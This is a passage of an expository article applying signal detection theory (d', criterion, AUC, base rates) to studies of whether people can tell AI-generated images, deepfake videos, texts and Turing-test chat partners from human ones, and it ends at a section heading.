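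Researchers should report the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d', c and the AUC, and calculate them for each judge before averaging. Suppose two judges both have a d' of 1, but one has a criterion (c) of 1 and the other −1. Averaging their hit rates (31% and 93%) and their false-alarm rates (7% and 69%) before calculating d' gives 0.6 instead of 1.

A judge who catches every AI item has a hit rate of 1, which causes a different problem because z(1) is infinite. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), dealt with this by adding 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers for each kind of item. With this correction, a judge who catches all 20 AI items has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

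Some tests also offer a "not sure" button. *TRIG* (2026), which compared pairs of images, describes the trade-off: the button gives more faithful data when people really cannot tell two things apart, but those trials no longer help to decide the result. In a single-item test, the treatment of these answers can also change the headline. Suppose the imaginary judge presses "not sure" whenever the evidence is within half a standard deviation of the usual line. That happens for 38% of the AI items and 24% of the human ones, and the results depend on what the researchers do next:

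| Treatment of "not sure" | Pass rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as "human" | 69% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Count it as "AI" | 31% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Leave it out | 50% | 9% | 1.35 |

Leaving out "not sure" answers removes the hardest items and makes the judge look more sensitive. Treating them as the midpoint of the confidence scale keeps every answer and adds one more point to the ROC curve. Researchers should state their rule before they see the data, since otherwise they could pick whichever rule gives the pass rate they prefer.

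### When one kind of item varies more

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally for AI and human items. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that in detection experiments the evidence often varies more when the target is present than when it is absent. This could happen with AI images if some show a hand with six fingers and others have no visible fault. The evidence could instead vary more for human items, for example if the essays come from both schoolchildren and professors while a chatbot writes all of its essays in one style.

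Suppose the evidence from AI items has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and a mean of 1.58. These values keep the AUC at 0.76, the same as the imaginary judge's. The usual formula now gives a different d' for each position of the line, measured from the human mean:

| Position of the line | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 50% | 0.79 |
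| 1 | 61% | 16% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 42% | 2% | 1.79 |

A researcher might tell one group of judges to flag anything suspicious and another to flag an item only when they are nearly certain. If the groups' results matched the top and bottom rows, the researcher would conclude from d' that the second group was more than twice as sensitive, although only the criterion had changed. The AUC would be the same for both groups, so it is a safer measure than d' when the variances may differ.

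Confidence ratings make it possible to check the assumption of equal variances. If both evidence curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for each point on the ROC curve produces a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the evidence for human items divided by that for AI items. The slope is 1 when the variances are equal, and 0.5 in this example. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* plots such lines for two people who took a listening test. The assumption held for one and clearly failed for the other, so checking only the group average might miss the problem.

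*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* gives a version of d' that allows for unequal variances:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

This gives 1.0 for all three rows of the table, and it equals the ordinary d' when s is 1. It needs an estimate of s, so only studies that collected ratings can use it.

Two judges with the same AUC can still differ in ways that may matter in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the judge in this example catches 42% of AI items, while the original imaginary judge catches only 16%. A university that can tolerate very few false accusations would care about that difference, so a paper should include the ROC curve as well as the AUC.

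### Single-item tests called "forced choice"

Many papers call a single-item test "two-alternative forced choice" because the judge chooses between two answers. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses the term for a task in which people saw one picture for half a second and then chose "rabbit" or "duck". Some methods papers define the term broadly enough to allow this. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) defines the method by its two possible answers, which can be yes or no about a single display. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) states that it uses "forced-choice" in a broad sense that covers single items.

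The formula for pairs requires the narrower sense, in which the alternatives are the places or times at which the target might appear. *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022) illustrates this with faint pulses of light. In a forced-choice trial, the observer says which of two intervals contained the pulse, not whether there was one.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 adults sort portraits into "REAL" and "AI", one at a time. They call this a yes/no task in their introduction and two-alternative forced choice in their discussion. In a later paper with two colleagues, where they also tested AI models, they use the same human data and call the task yes/no. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* has both a single-face "forced-choice task" and a "2AFC" task with two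 faces side by side, which a reader skimming the paper could easily mistake for the same test.

A paper's methods section usually shows whether judges saw one item at a time or two. If the buttons are labelled "AI" and "human", the test almost certainly used single items. If they are labelled "left" and "right" or "first" and "second", the judge was choosing between two items. Another check is whether a judge could have called every item human, which is possible with single items but not with pairs in which one item must be AI.

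A study can describe its materials as pairs and still show judges one item at a time. Kim and Kim made two AI versions of each photograph but never showed a photograph and its AI versions together. Josephs and colleagues prepared 300 pairs of real and fake videos, but each participant watched one video at a time.

Mistaking a single-item test for a test with pairs makes the estimate of d' too low. Kim and Kim's participants were right 85% of the time and leaned towards neither answer, which gives a d' of 2.1. The formula for pairs would give 1.5. The error is proportionally larger when judges lean towards one answer. The imaginary judge's accuracy of 67% would become a d' of 0.62 instead of 1. The name can also mislead researchers into thinking that the test has removed the effect of the criterion, so they may see no reason to report false alarms.

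### What published single-item tests have found

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, showed items one at a time because they wanted the test to resemble scrolling through a social media feed. They write that people in everyday life do not get forced choices, instant feedback, unlimited time or information about how much of the material is synthetic. Their 1,276 participants in North America scrolled through images, audio clips and videos, and were reminded to go at their usual browsing speed. They got 51.2% of answers right.

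The paper reports that participants recognised 64.6% of the authentic items and 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d' of 0.09 and a c of 0.33. People with so little sensitivity would get only 52% or 53% of pairs right, so the low accuracy here does reflect participants' inability to tell the items apart. The 26-point gap between the two rates comes almost entirely from their tendency to answer "real". Without it, they would have recognised about 52% of each kind of item.

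This d' is only approximate because it pools the answers of people who probably had different criteria, which tends to make d' too low. For videos with sound, participants had four options, since the picture, the sound, both or neither could be synthetic. If only the exact answer counted as correct, someone guessing would have scored 25% on those clips, not 50%. The synthetic items came from generators available before 2024, so the result does not describe current ones. The test also differed from ordinary browsing, because participants knew they were looking for synthetic media and the items had no captions, comments or sources.

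*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports a slightly better result but has a stronger title. Its 165 users correctly classified 55.8% of real pictures and 51.8% of AI ones, for a d' of 0.19. Their average accuracy of 53.8% was poor, but it was more than three standard errors above chance, so the data do not support the claim that they were unable to do the task.

*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* has the opposite mismatch. It reports a high average d' of 1.64 for online posts but describes this as slightly better than random guessing. An unbiased judge with that d' would judge 79% of single posts and 88% of pairs correctly. Since d' has no upper limit and few readers know what counts as a large value, papers that report it should also give the accuracy it implies.

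Ivory and colleagues begin their paper by saying that synthetic faces and voices have become indistinguishable from real ones for typical people, but their own participants beat chance on both. The 172 young adults in the analysis saw each face for 2.75 seconds and could play each voice only once. These were the results:

| Material | Pass rate | Human items judged human | Accuracy | Average d' |
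|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 43% | 74% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Voices | 49% | 56% | 54% | 0.20 |

The pass rates for faces and voices differ by only six points, although participants' d' was about four times as high for faces. If the items were shown in pairs, the same d' values would give about 73% accuracy for faces and 56% for voices. The researchers report d' directly and treat human items as the signal. Treating AI items as the signal instead changes the criterion from −0.24 to 0.24 for faces and from −0.07 to 0.07 for voices. Both values indicate a lean towards answering "human".

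They also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. These figures measure how well participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, not how well they did on the detection task. The value near 0.5 for voices means that participants did not know when they were right, but they could still have been right more often than chance.

The result shows that not all synthetic faces are indistinguishable from real ones. It does not prove that earlier studies were wrong to call synthetic faces indistinguishable, because many of them used faces from an older type of generator, whereas these came from Adobe Firefly. The participants here also studied four labelled examples of each kind first.

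Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted the proportion of correct answers and the number of judges from each, but did not separate the different kinds of test or record false alarms. The summary figures therefore can't be used to calculate d', although some of the original studies report enough to do so. For example, according to the review's table, 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Those rates imply a d' of 0.53, or about 65% accuracy in pairs, yet Ramos counts the study among 17 that cast doubt on whether people do better than chance.

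Some of the figures in the review are hit rates, not overall accuracies. The lowest, 28%, is the chance that an instructor would correctly identify a machine translation. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether the instructors were worse than chance or just leaned towards answering "human". The same applies to a study in which people recognised only 29% of the images from one generator, FLUX.1-dev, as AI-generated. Their d' would be 0 if they had correctly accepted 71% of the real photographs, and 1.1 if they had accepted 95%.

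Ramos also calculated a confidence interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates, and only eight of the intervals lay entirely above 50%. Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many items each had judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their interval includes 50% because they count as only two observations. This is a reasonable precaution against assuming that other raters would do as well, but it also means that many of the intervals include 50% because the panels were small, not because the judges were unable to detect AI.

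The review suggests that people recognise synthetic voices more easily than images, and images more easily than text. All three of its estimates for voices were reliably above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. But when Ivory and colleagues had the same people judge both voices and faces, the synthetic faces were easier to recognise. The order in the review may therefore reflect the generators, judges and tests in each study more than any general difference between the media.

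## The two designs compared on similar material

According to signal detection theory, hits and false alarms from a single-item test should predict how often the same judges would pick the right item from a pair. Few researchers have run both tests on the same material, but a deepfake study and a series of Turing tests allow a rough check. Participants in the deepfake study saw videos in pairs and then singly. In the Turing tests, judges chatted with one partner in some experiments and two in others.

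### Deepfakes side by side and singly

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has altered someone's face so that they seem to do or say something they didn't. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on a public website. Nearly all of their videos came from a collection made for a contest between automatic detectors. Each lasts ten seconds and shows an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial, so viewers had to rely on what they could see.

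In the paired experiment, 5,524 visitors to the site saw a deepfake beside the original video and said which was the deepfake. Vitak quotes Groh in *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?* as saying that people were right about 80% of the time. More than 83% of participants answered correctly on half of the 56 pairs, but fewer than 50% did on three others.

In the single-video experiment, 9,188 visitors and 304 paid participants from the United States saw one video at a time, knowing that half were deepfakes. They answered on a slider from complete confidence that the video was not a deepfake to complete confidence that it was. Paid participants were right 66% of the time and visitors 69%. Visitors who judged at least ten videos were right 72% of the time.

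The theory predicts a drop of about this size. Accuracy of 80% on pairs corresponds to a d' of 1.19, and an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would classify 72% of single videos correctly.

The prediction can also run in the other direction, from single videos to pairs. The researchers had altered half of the single videos, for example by turning them upside down or covering the actor's eyes. For the unaltered ones, their supplement gives these hits and false alarms, leaving out the 6.6% of answers at the exact middle of the slider:

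| Judges of single videos | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Predicted accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | 60% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 74% |
| Visitors | 68% | 22% | 1.22 | 0.15 | 81% |

Everyone in the paired experiment was a visitor, so the relevant prediction is in the second row, and it is very close to Groh's 80%. If the undecided visitors had guessed and been right half the time, the prediction would be 79%. Comparing the paired experiment with the paid participants instead would give a gap of 14 points, but about six of those points would come from the change of judges, not the design.

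The close match is partly luck, because the experiments differed in more than the number of videos on the screen. For the paired experiment, Groh and colleagues used a different set of deepfakes, choosing ones that had fooled their own neural network and then removing those with obvious flickering. Removing these probably made the pairs harder, since a flickering face raised paid participants' accuracy by 24 points in the single-video experiment. But each deepfake also appeared beside the video it was made from, which made the pairs easier because differences in the face stood out against an identical background. The √2 formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes the items are unrelated. Visitors also learned the right answer after every pair, although their accuracy did not measurably improve over the first ten.

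The slider also complicates the comparison because it let people remain undecided, which the paired test did not. After each answer, the website showed people a detector's verdict on the same video and let them change their minds. The figures above come from their answers before they saw the verdict, but earlier verdicts could still have influenced how they judged later videos. With each video, the paid participants became about 0.9% more likely to call the next one a deepfake. By the end they caught more deepfakes but also mislabeled more real videos, so their overall accuracy did not change. A drift like this moves the criterion and would not affect a choice between two videos.

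A pass rate can stay the same even when sensitivity changes. Turning single videos upside down left the paid participants' hit rate at 60% but raised their false-alarm rate from 25% to 36%, so d' fell from 0.92 to 0.62. A study that showed only deepfakes would have found no effect. In the paired experiment, turning both videos upside down reduced accuracy by 5.6 points, so the effect was visible without a separate count of false alarms.

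### How the detector's ranking changed

Groh and colleagues also compared people with the contest's winning detector, and the ranking reversed between the two experiments. Of the 882 visitors who judged at least ten pairs, 82% did better than the detector. With single videos, only 27% of visitors who judged at least ten videos and 13% of paid participants did better than the detector.

The detector was never tested on the 56 pairs, so these results don't show that people are better than machines at comparing videos but worse at judging them singly. The detector's 65% score in the first comparison was its accuracy on 4,000 single videos from the contest. In the second comparison, it classified the same 50 videos that the participants judged and got 80% right. Its score rose by 15 points because the sample was different, whereas the participants' scores fell when they moved from pairs to single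 videos.

The first comparison also measured people's accuracy on pairs but the detector's on single videos. An unbiased detector that gets 65% of single videos right would get about 71% of pairs right, which narrows the gap with people's 80% from fifteen points to nine.

The AUC gives a fairer comparison. On the 50 shared videos, the detector's AUC was 0.957, so it would have identified the deepfake in about 96% of the possible pairs, compared with the 81% predicted for visitors. The detector therefore outperforms visitors on those videos in either design, so the choice of videos explains the reversal better than the format does. Rankings also depended on the material in the later *Is this real?*, where a detector did better than people on still images of faces, but people did better than a different detector on videos.

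### Turing tests with one witness

In a Turing test, the "item" is a conversation, and the witness is the person or machine being judged, so a test with one witness is a single-item test. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, divided 500 people into five groups. One group served as human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups chatted by text for five minutes with one witness, then said whether it was human or AI. The witness was a person, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

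Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and real people human in 67%. If they could not tell the two apart, they would have called both human equally often, but the paper reports that this 13-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). The paper's title is based on a different comparison, in which the 54% rate for GPT-4 does not differ significantly from 50%. Judges correctly identified GPT-4 as AI in 46% of games (the hit rate) and mistook real people for AI in 33% (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d' of 0.34, low but above zero.

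Jones and Bergen defend a 50% pass rate as the benchmark because it means that judges do no better than chance at identifying machines. That is true only of the games with an AI, and the benchmark doesn't account for how often the same judges accept real people as human. GPT-3.5 had a pass rate of exactly 50%, which would make it a perfect imitation by this benchmark, but the judges were slightly better at telling it from people than at telling GPT-4 from people.

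The same research group had run a similar public test online a year earlier, reported by Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, and later repeated the 2024 experiment with undergraduates and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, include the repeat. The last column of this table uses the √2 formula to estimate how often each system would beat a person if judges spoke to both:

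| System and year of report | AI judged human | Real people judged human | d' | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (2024) | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 38% |
| GPT-4, best prompt (2023) | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 38% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 41% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 55% |

Each judge in the 2024 experiment gave only one verdict, so the d' values pool judges with different criteria. Because of this pooling, the true sensitivity to GPT-4 may have been somewhat higher than 0.34.

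Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, used the undergraduates' games to compare people who held a conversation with people who only read it. They took 616 games, 395 with AI witnesses and 221 with human ones, and gave the transcripts to 50 other participants from the same student population. Each participant judged 50 conversations.

The live judges were right in 64% of games and the readers in 60%. Taken alone, neither figure is evidence of any ability, since a judge who answered "AI" every time would also have scored 64%. The results for each kind of witness are more informative:

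| Judges | AI witnesses judged AI | Human witnesses judged AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live judges | 60% | 29% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Transcript readers | 53% | 27% | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Both groups could tell AI and human witnesses apart to some extent. With equal numbers of each, live judges would have been about 65.5% accurate and readers about 63%. Part of the original four-point gap therefore came from the readers' stronger tendency to answer "human", which lowered their accuracy more because most of the witnesses were AI. Rathi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, although the live judges had chosen their own questions and could see how quickly the witness replied.

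These d' values average over very different AI witnesses. Most were versions of GPT-4o given one of nine prompts, or written instructions on how to behave. Readers had a d' of 1.79 for ELIZA and 1.14 for GPT-4o when it was instructed only to persuade the judge that it was human. The d' fell to 0.25 when GPT-4o was instructed to be sarcastic and moody. When it was instructed to write informally with spelling mistakes, readers judged it human 84% of the time and real people human 73% of the time, for a d' of −0.38. Any claim about whether people can recognise GPT-4o in conversation therefore needs to specify the prompt.

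### Turing tests with two witnesses

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account of the experiment in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants took turns as judges and human witnesses, and judges held both chats at once on a split screen for up to five minutes.

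The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt and ELIZA served as weaker opponents, to check that judges were able to spot a machine at all. These were the win rates over about 1,000 games, with d' calculated from the overall figure:

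| AI witness | Prompt | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 18% | 27% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% | 1.14 |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and moved d' by about 1.4, more than the difference between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. They accept that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human. The result therefore applies to a model with a carefully chosen prompt, which the researchers picked after comparing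 five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% with the persona prompt combines two groups that leaned in opposite directions, which makes it look close to chance. Undergraduates chose LLaMa over the human in 45% of games, which could easily be chance, while Prolific participants chose it in 65%, which is too often to be chance. If two groups of judges detect the same difference but interpret it in opposite ways, their average can be exactly 50% even though neither group is guessing.

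Jones and Bergen consider the two-witness test harder for a machine, because judges can compare it directly with a person and know that exactly one witness is human. The theory agrees that judges should be more accurate but predicts that their d' should stay the same. Two systems took part in both kinds of test with similar groups of judges, so their win rates can be predicted from the one-witness results:

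| System | Judges | d' with one witness | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Prolific participants | 1.21 | 20% | 27% |
| ELIZA | Undergraduates | 1.79 | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | Undergraduates | 1.14 | 21% | 17% |

The undergraduates' one-witness figures come from the transcript readers, and each actual win rate comes from fewer than 75 games, so errors of several points are unsurprising. The predictions are about right overall. For ELIZA, though, the actual win rates are almost exactly what the theory predicts for judges who gain nothing from comparison (27% and 19%). One possible reason is that, unlike judges shown a second photograph, these judges had to split five minutes between two conversations, which may have left them with weaker evidence about each witness.

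Win rates and pass rates measure different things, but they are often compared directly. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular people, compares GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the 49.7% pass rate of the best GPT-4 prompt from 2023. GPT-4's predicted win rate is 38%, so the improvement in win rate was about 35 points instead of 23. Comparing pass rates would give a different gap again, because judges who accepted 67% of real people as human and had a d' of −0.87 would accept GPT-4.5 about 90% of the time.

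### Longer conversations and other models

Five minutes may be too short for judges to find a machine's weaknesses. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the two-witness test with 205 Prolific participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The d' values are −0.33, −0.20 and 1.36 respectively. Even with the extra time, judges did not identify the two language models more often than chance. The longer games may have made LLaMa less convincing, since it had won 65% of the shorter games with Prolific participants, but the difference is small enough to be chance. GPT-5 won less often than GPT-4.5, which could be due to either the model or the longer conversations, because both changed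 at once.

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got a very different result with two witnesses. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 games with no time limit, and 36 of the judges identified it correctly, an accuracy of 97% and a d' of about 2.7. They also ran a game in which a man pretended to be a woman. Alan Turing introduced his test with this game, asking whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man. On that reading, the standard for a machine is how often a human impostor fools judges, which need not be 50%.

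Judges could identify one version of one model in Temtsin and colleagues' test, but could not identify some later models in Jones and Bergen's. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different models, instructions and time limits. GPT-5's result suggests that more time doesn't always let judges identify a well-prompted model, so the judges' success in the first test probably had more to do with the system than with the unlimited time. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt lost 79% of its five-minute games to people, so an older model could plausibly have lost nearly all of its games without a time limit.

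More recently, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a language model in Finland, where its researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct final verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in three. The opinions they recorded during the games were also almost evenly split, with 66 right and 70 wrong. The paper concludes that the model passed because the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, however, the true accuracy among decided judges could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, and the top of that range is higher than the accuracy judges achieved against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt.

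### Why a 73% win rate is not indistinguishability

Since judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, they were right in only 27%, well below the 50% expected if they could find no difference. The √2 formula gives

d' = √2 × z(0.27) = 1.41 × (−0.61) = −0.87

The minus sign means that GPT-4.5 gave judges less evidence of AI origin, on average, than real people did. The difference is close in size to the imaginary judge's d' of 1. That judge correctly picks the AI item in 76% of pairs, and these judges could have identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games by reversing every answer. They had information that distinguished the two witnesses but misinterpreted it, as the control groups did with synthetic faces.

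Judges received no feedback between games, so they could not discover the mistake. If they had learned after each game which witness was the machine, some might have started to distrust the witness who seemed most human. That strategy would work only while models kept the same style, and it would be useless against a model that was indistinguishable from people.

The judges' explanations suggest how their expectations misled them. They often said they chose a witness because of its language, such as a typing error. Some even chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen conclude that a Turing test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or departs from the judge's idea of an AI. A machine can therefore do better than real people, who aren't trying as deliberately to match the judge's idea of a human.

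Jones and Bergen raise the objection themselves, writing that if machines differ significantly from real humans, even favourably, this "might suggest they have failed at the test of indistinguishability." They reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win more often because of personality or way of speaking. A successful machine only has to seem more human than most people do, just as it might write better poetry than most people. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

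The reply does show that a win rate of 73% need not come from anything peculiar to machines. GPT-4.5 played the same character in all 254 of its persona games, and judges may have been responding to that character. A charming person who played 254 games against randomly chosen strangers might also win 73% of them.

But it doesn't make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from the people it played against. A judge who knew the charming person's style could also distinguish them from other people. For two randomly chosen people, the average win rate has to be 50%, because every win for one is a loss for the other. GPT-4.5's win rate was well above that among both undergraduates and Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen's statement that a machine with a 50% win rate is indistinguishable from a person therefore does not apply to their most successful model.

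A further experiment could separate the effect of the persona from that of the model by giving the persona prompt to some of the human witnesses. If they also won about 73% of games against people without it, and about half of their games against GPT-4.5, the persona would explain the result. If GPT-4.5 still won or lost most games against them, judges would be responding to something else. Individual people's win rates would help too, but each participant in the five-minute test was a witness in only four games, too few to distinguish persuasiveness from luck.

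The distinction matters less under Turing's rule, by which a machine passes if judges cannot reliably identify the human. For someone worried about impersonation, a win rate of 73% is more worrying than 50%, because judges took the machine for the human more often than they chose the actual person. But it does not support Jones's remark, in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, that it is relatively easy to make these models "indistinguishable from humans". LLaMa's 56% in the longer games is better evidence because it is closer to 50%, but it applies only to those judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best AI judge identified the human dialogue in 78% of pairs.

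## Choosing the share of AI items

Researchers running a single-item test must choose the share of AI items, known as the prevalence or base rate. Many choose half, although the share people encounter outside the test may be much lower or higher. Prevalence affects both how readily judges answer "AI" and how often that answer is right. Either effect can make people look worse at detecting AI even when their sensitivity stays the same.

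### The best criterion for a given share

A judge who knows that AI items are rare should require more evidence before calling an item AI. Signal detection theory gives exactly how much evidence to require if the judge wants to get as many answers right as possible.

Let p be the share of items that are AI. Before looking at an item, the judge can put the odds that it is AI at p/(1 − p), which is 1 to 4 if AI items make up 20%. The item then gives the judge an amount of evidence, x. The height of the AI curve at x divided by the height of the human curve, called the likelihood ratio, shows how much more often AI items than human ones produce that amount. For two normal curves of equal width it is e^(d'x − d'²/2). Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the odds after looking, and the judge should answer "AI" if they are better than even. Taking logarithms, that happens when

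d'x − d'²/2 > ln[(1 − p)/p]

Dividing by d' puts the line at x = d'/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d'. The midpoint between the curves is d'/2, so the criterion that maximises accuracy is

c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

For a judge with a d' of 1, it works out like this:

| Share of AI items | Best criterion c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69.1% | 50% |
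| 20% | 1.39 | 19% | 3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 4.5% | 0.35% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.002% | almost 0 | 99.0% | 99% |

If 1% of items are AI, this judge should catch about two of every 100,000 AI items. The pass rate would be practically 100%, yet the judge would still pick the AI item in 76% of pairs. A d' of 1 is almost useless for raising accuracy here, because hardly any item gives strong enough evidence to overcome starting odds of 1 to 99. At the same 1% share, a judge with a d' of 3 would catch 49% of the AI items using the best criterion, which is 1.53.

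The imaginary judge's criterion of 0.5 would be the best choice if about 38% of the items were AI. A lean towards "human" may therefore be a sensible habit from places where AI items are less common than in the test, rather than a mistake.

The formula gives equal weight to both kinds of error. If a missed AI item did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be zero. A university that considers a false accusation worse than a missed case should require stronger evidence than the table suggests before labelling an item as AI.

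### Rare targets in visual search

People become more cautious when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people searching images often miss items that seldom appear. The same research group later had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, participants missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they had raised their criterion.

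*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a prevalence of about half with one of 30% or less, most often between 2% and 5%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect for psychology. These are standard deviations of scores among people, so 1.80 is not the change in c itself. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift was larger in experiments with a wider gap in prevalence and in those where people learned after every answer whether they were right.

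The true average may be somewhat smaller than 1.80, because the smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Even a target share of 1% may be higher than in some real tasks. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

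Searching a suitcase differs from judging an essay because a searcher can miss a gun by stopping before looking at it. But someone who almost never finds AI text may also start to read less carefully. They would then collect less evidence, which would lower their sensitivity in addition to any change in their criterion.

### What an "AI" verdict is worth

Prevalence affects the value of a verdict even if the judge never moves the criterion. The share of "AI" verdicts that are right is called the positive predictive value. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is

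pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The numerator is the share of all items that are AI and receive the verdict "AI". The denominator adds the human items that receive the same verdict. If the imaginary judge keeps a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, 1,000 items produce these results:

| Share of AI items | AI items called AI | Human items called AI | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right | Accuracy |
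|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 80 | 76% | 63% | 67% |
| 10% | 50 | 144 | 26% | 94% | 81% |
| 1% | 5 | 158 | 3% | 99% | 84% |

The judge's accuracy rises down the table while the "AI" verdicts become nearly worthless. Accuracy rises only because the judge is better at recognising human items and meets more of them. (The 76% in the first row matches this judge's accuracy in pairs by coincidence.)

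Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate is a quicker way to get the same figures. For the imaginary judge the result is about 3, so an "AI" verdict roughly triples the odds that an item is AI. Even odds become 3 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 33.

In the University of Reading exam study, AI wrote about 5% of the scripts, assuming the students wrote their own. Markers with the imaginary judge's hit and false-alarm rates would have flagged about 32 of the 63 AI scripts and 181 of the students' 1,134. Only 15% of the flagged scripts would have been written by AI.

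Much better detectors have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers one that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, which corresponds to a d' of 3.3. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 95 of them along with 495 human essays, so only 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half of the 10,000 are AI-generated, 95% of the flagged essays are. The same paper warns instructors about a detector that labels an essay "98% AI-generated". That number is the probability that an AI wrote the essay only if the detector was calibrated for the share of AI essays in that classroom.

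Raising the criterion makes an "AI" verdict more likely to be right but less common. At a prevalence of 10%, the best criterion is 2.20. If the imaginary judge adopted it, about 59% of the "AI" verdicts would be right, instead of 26%, but the judge would catch fewer than one AI item in twenty.

### Deepfake videos at 50% and 20%

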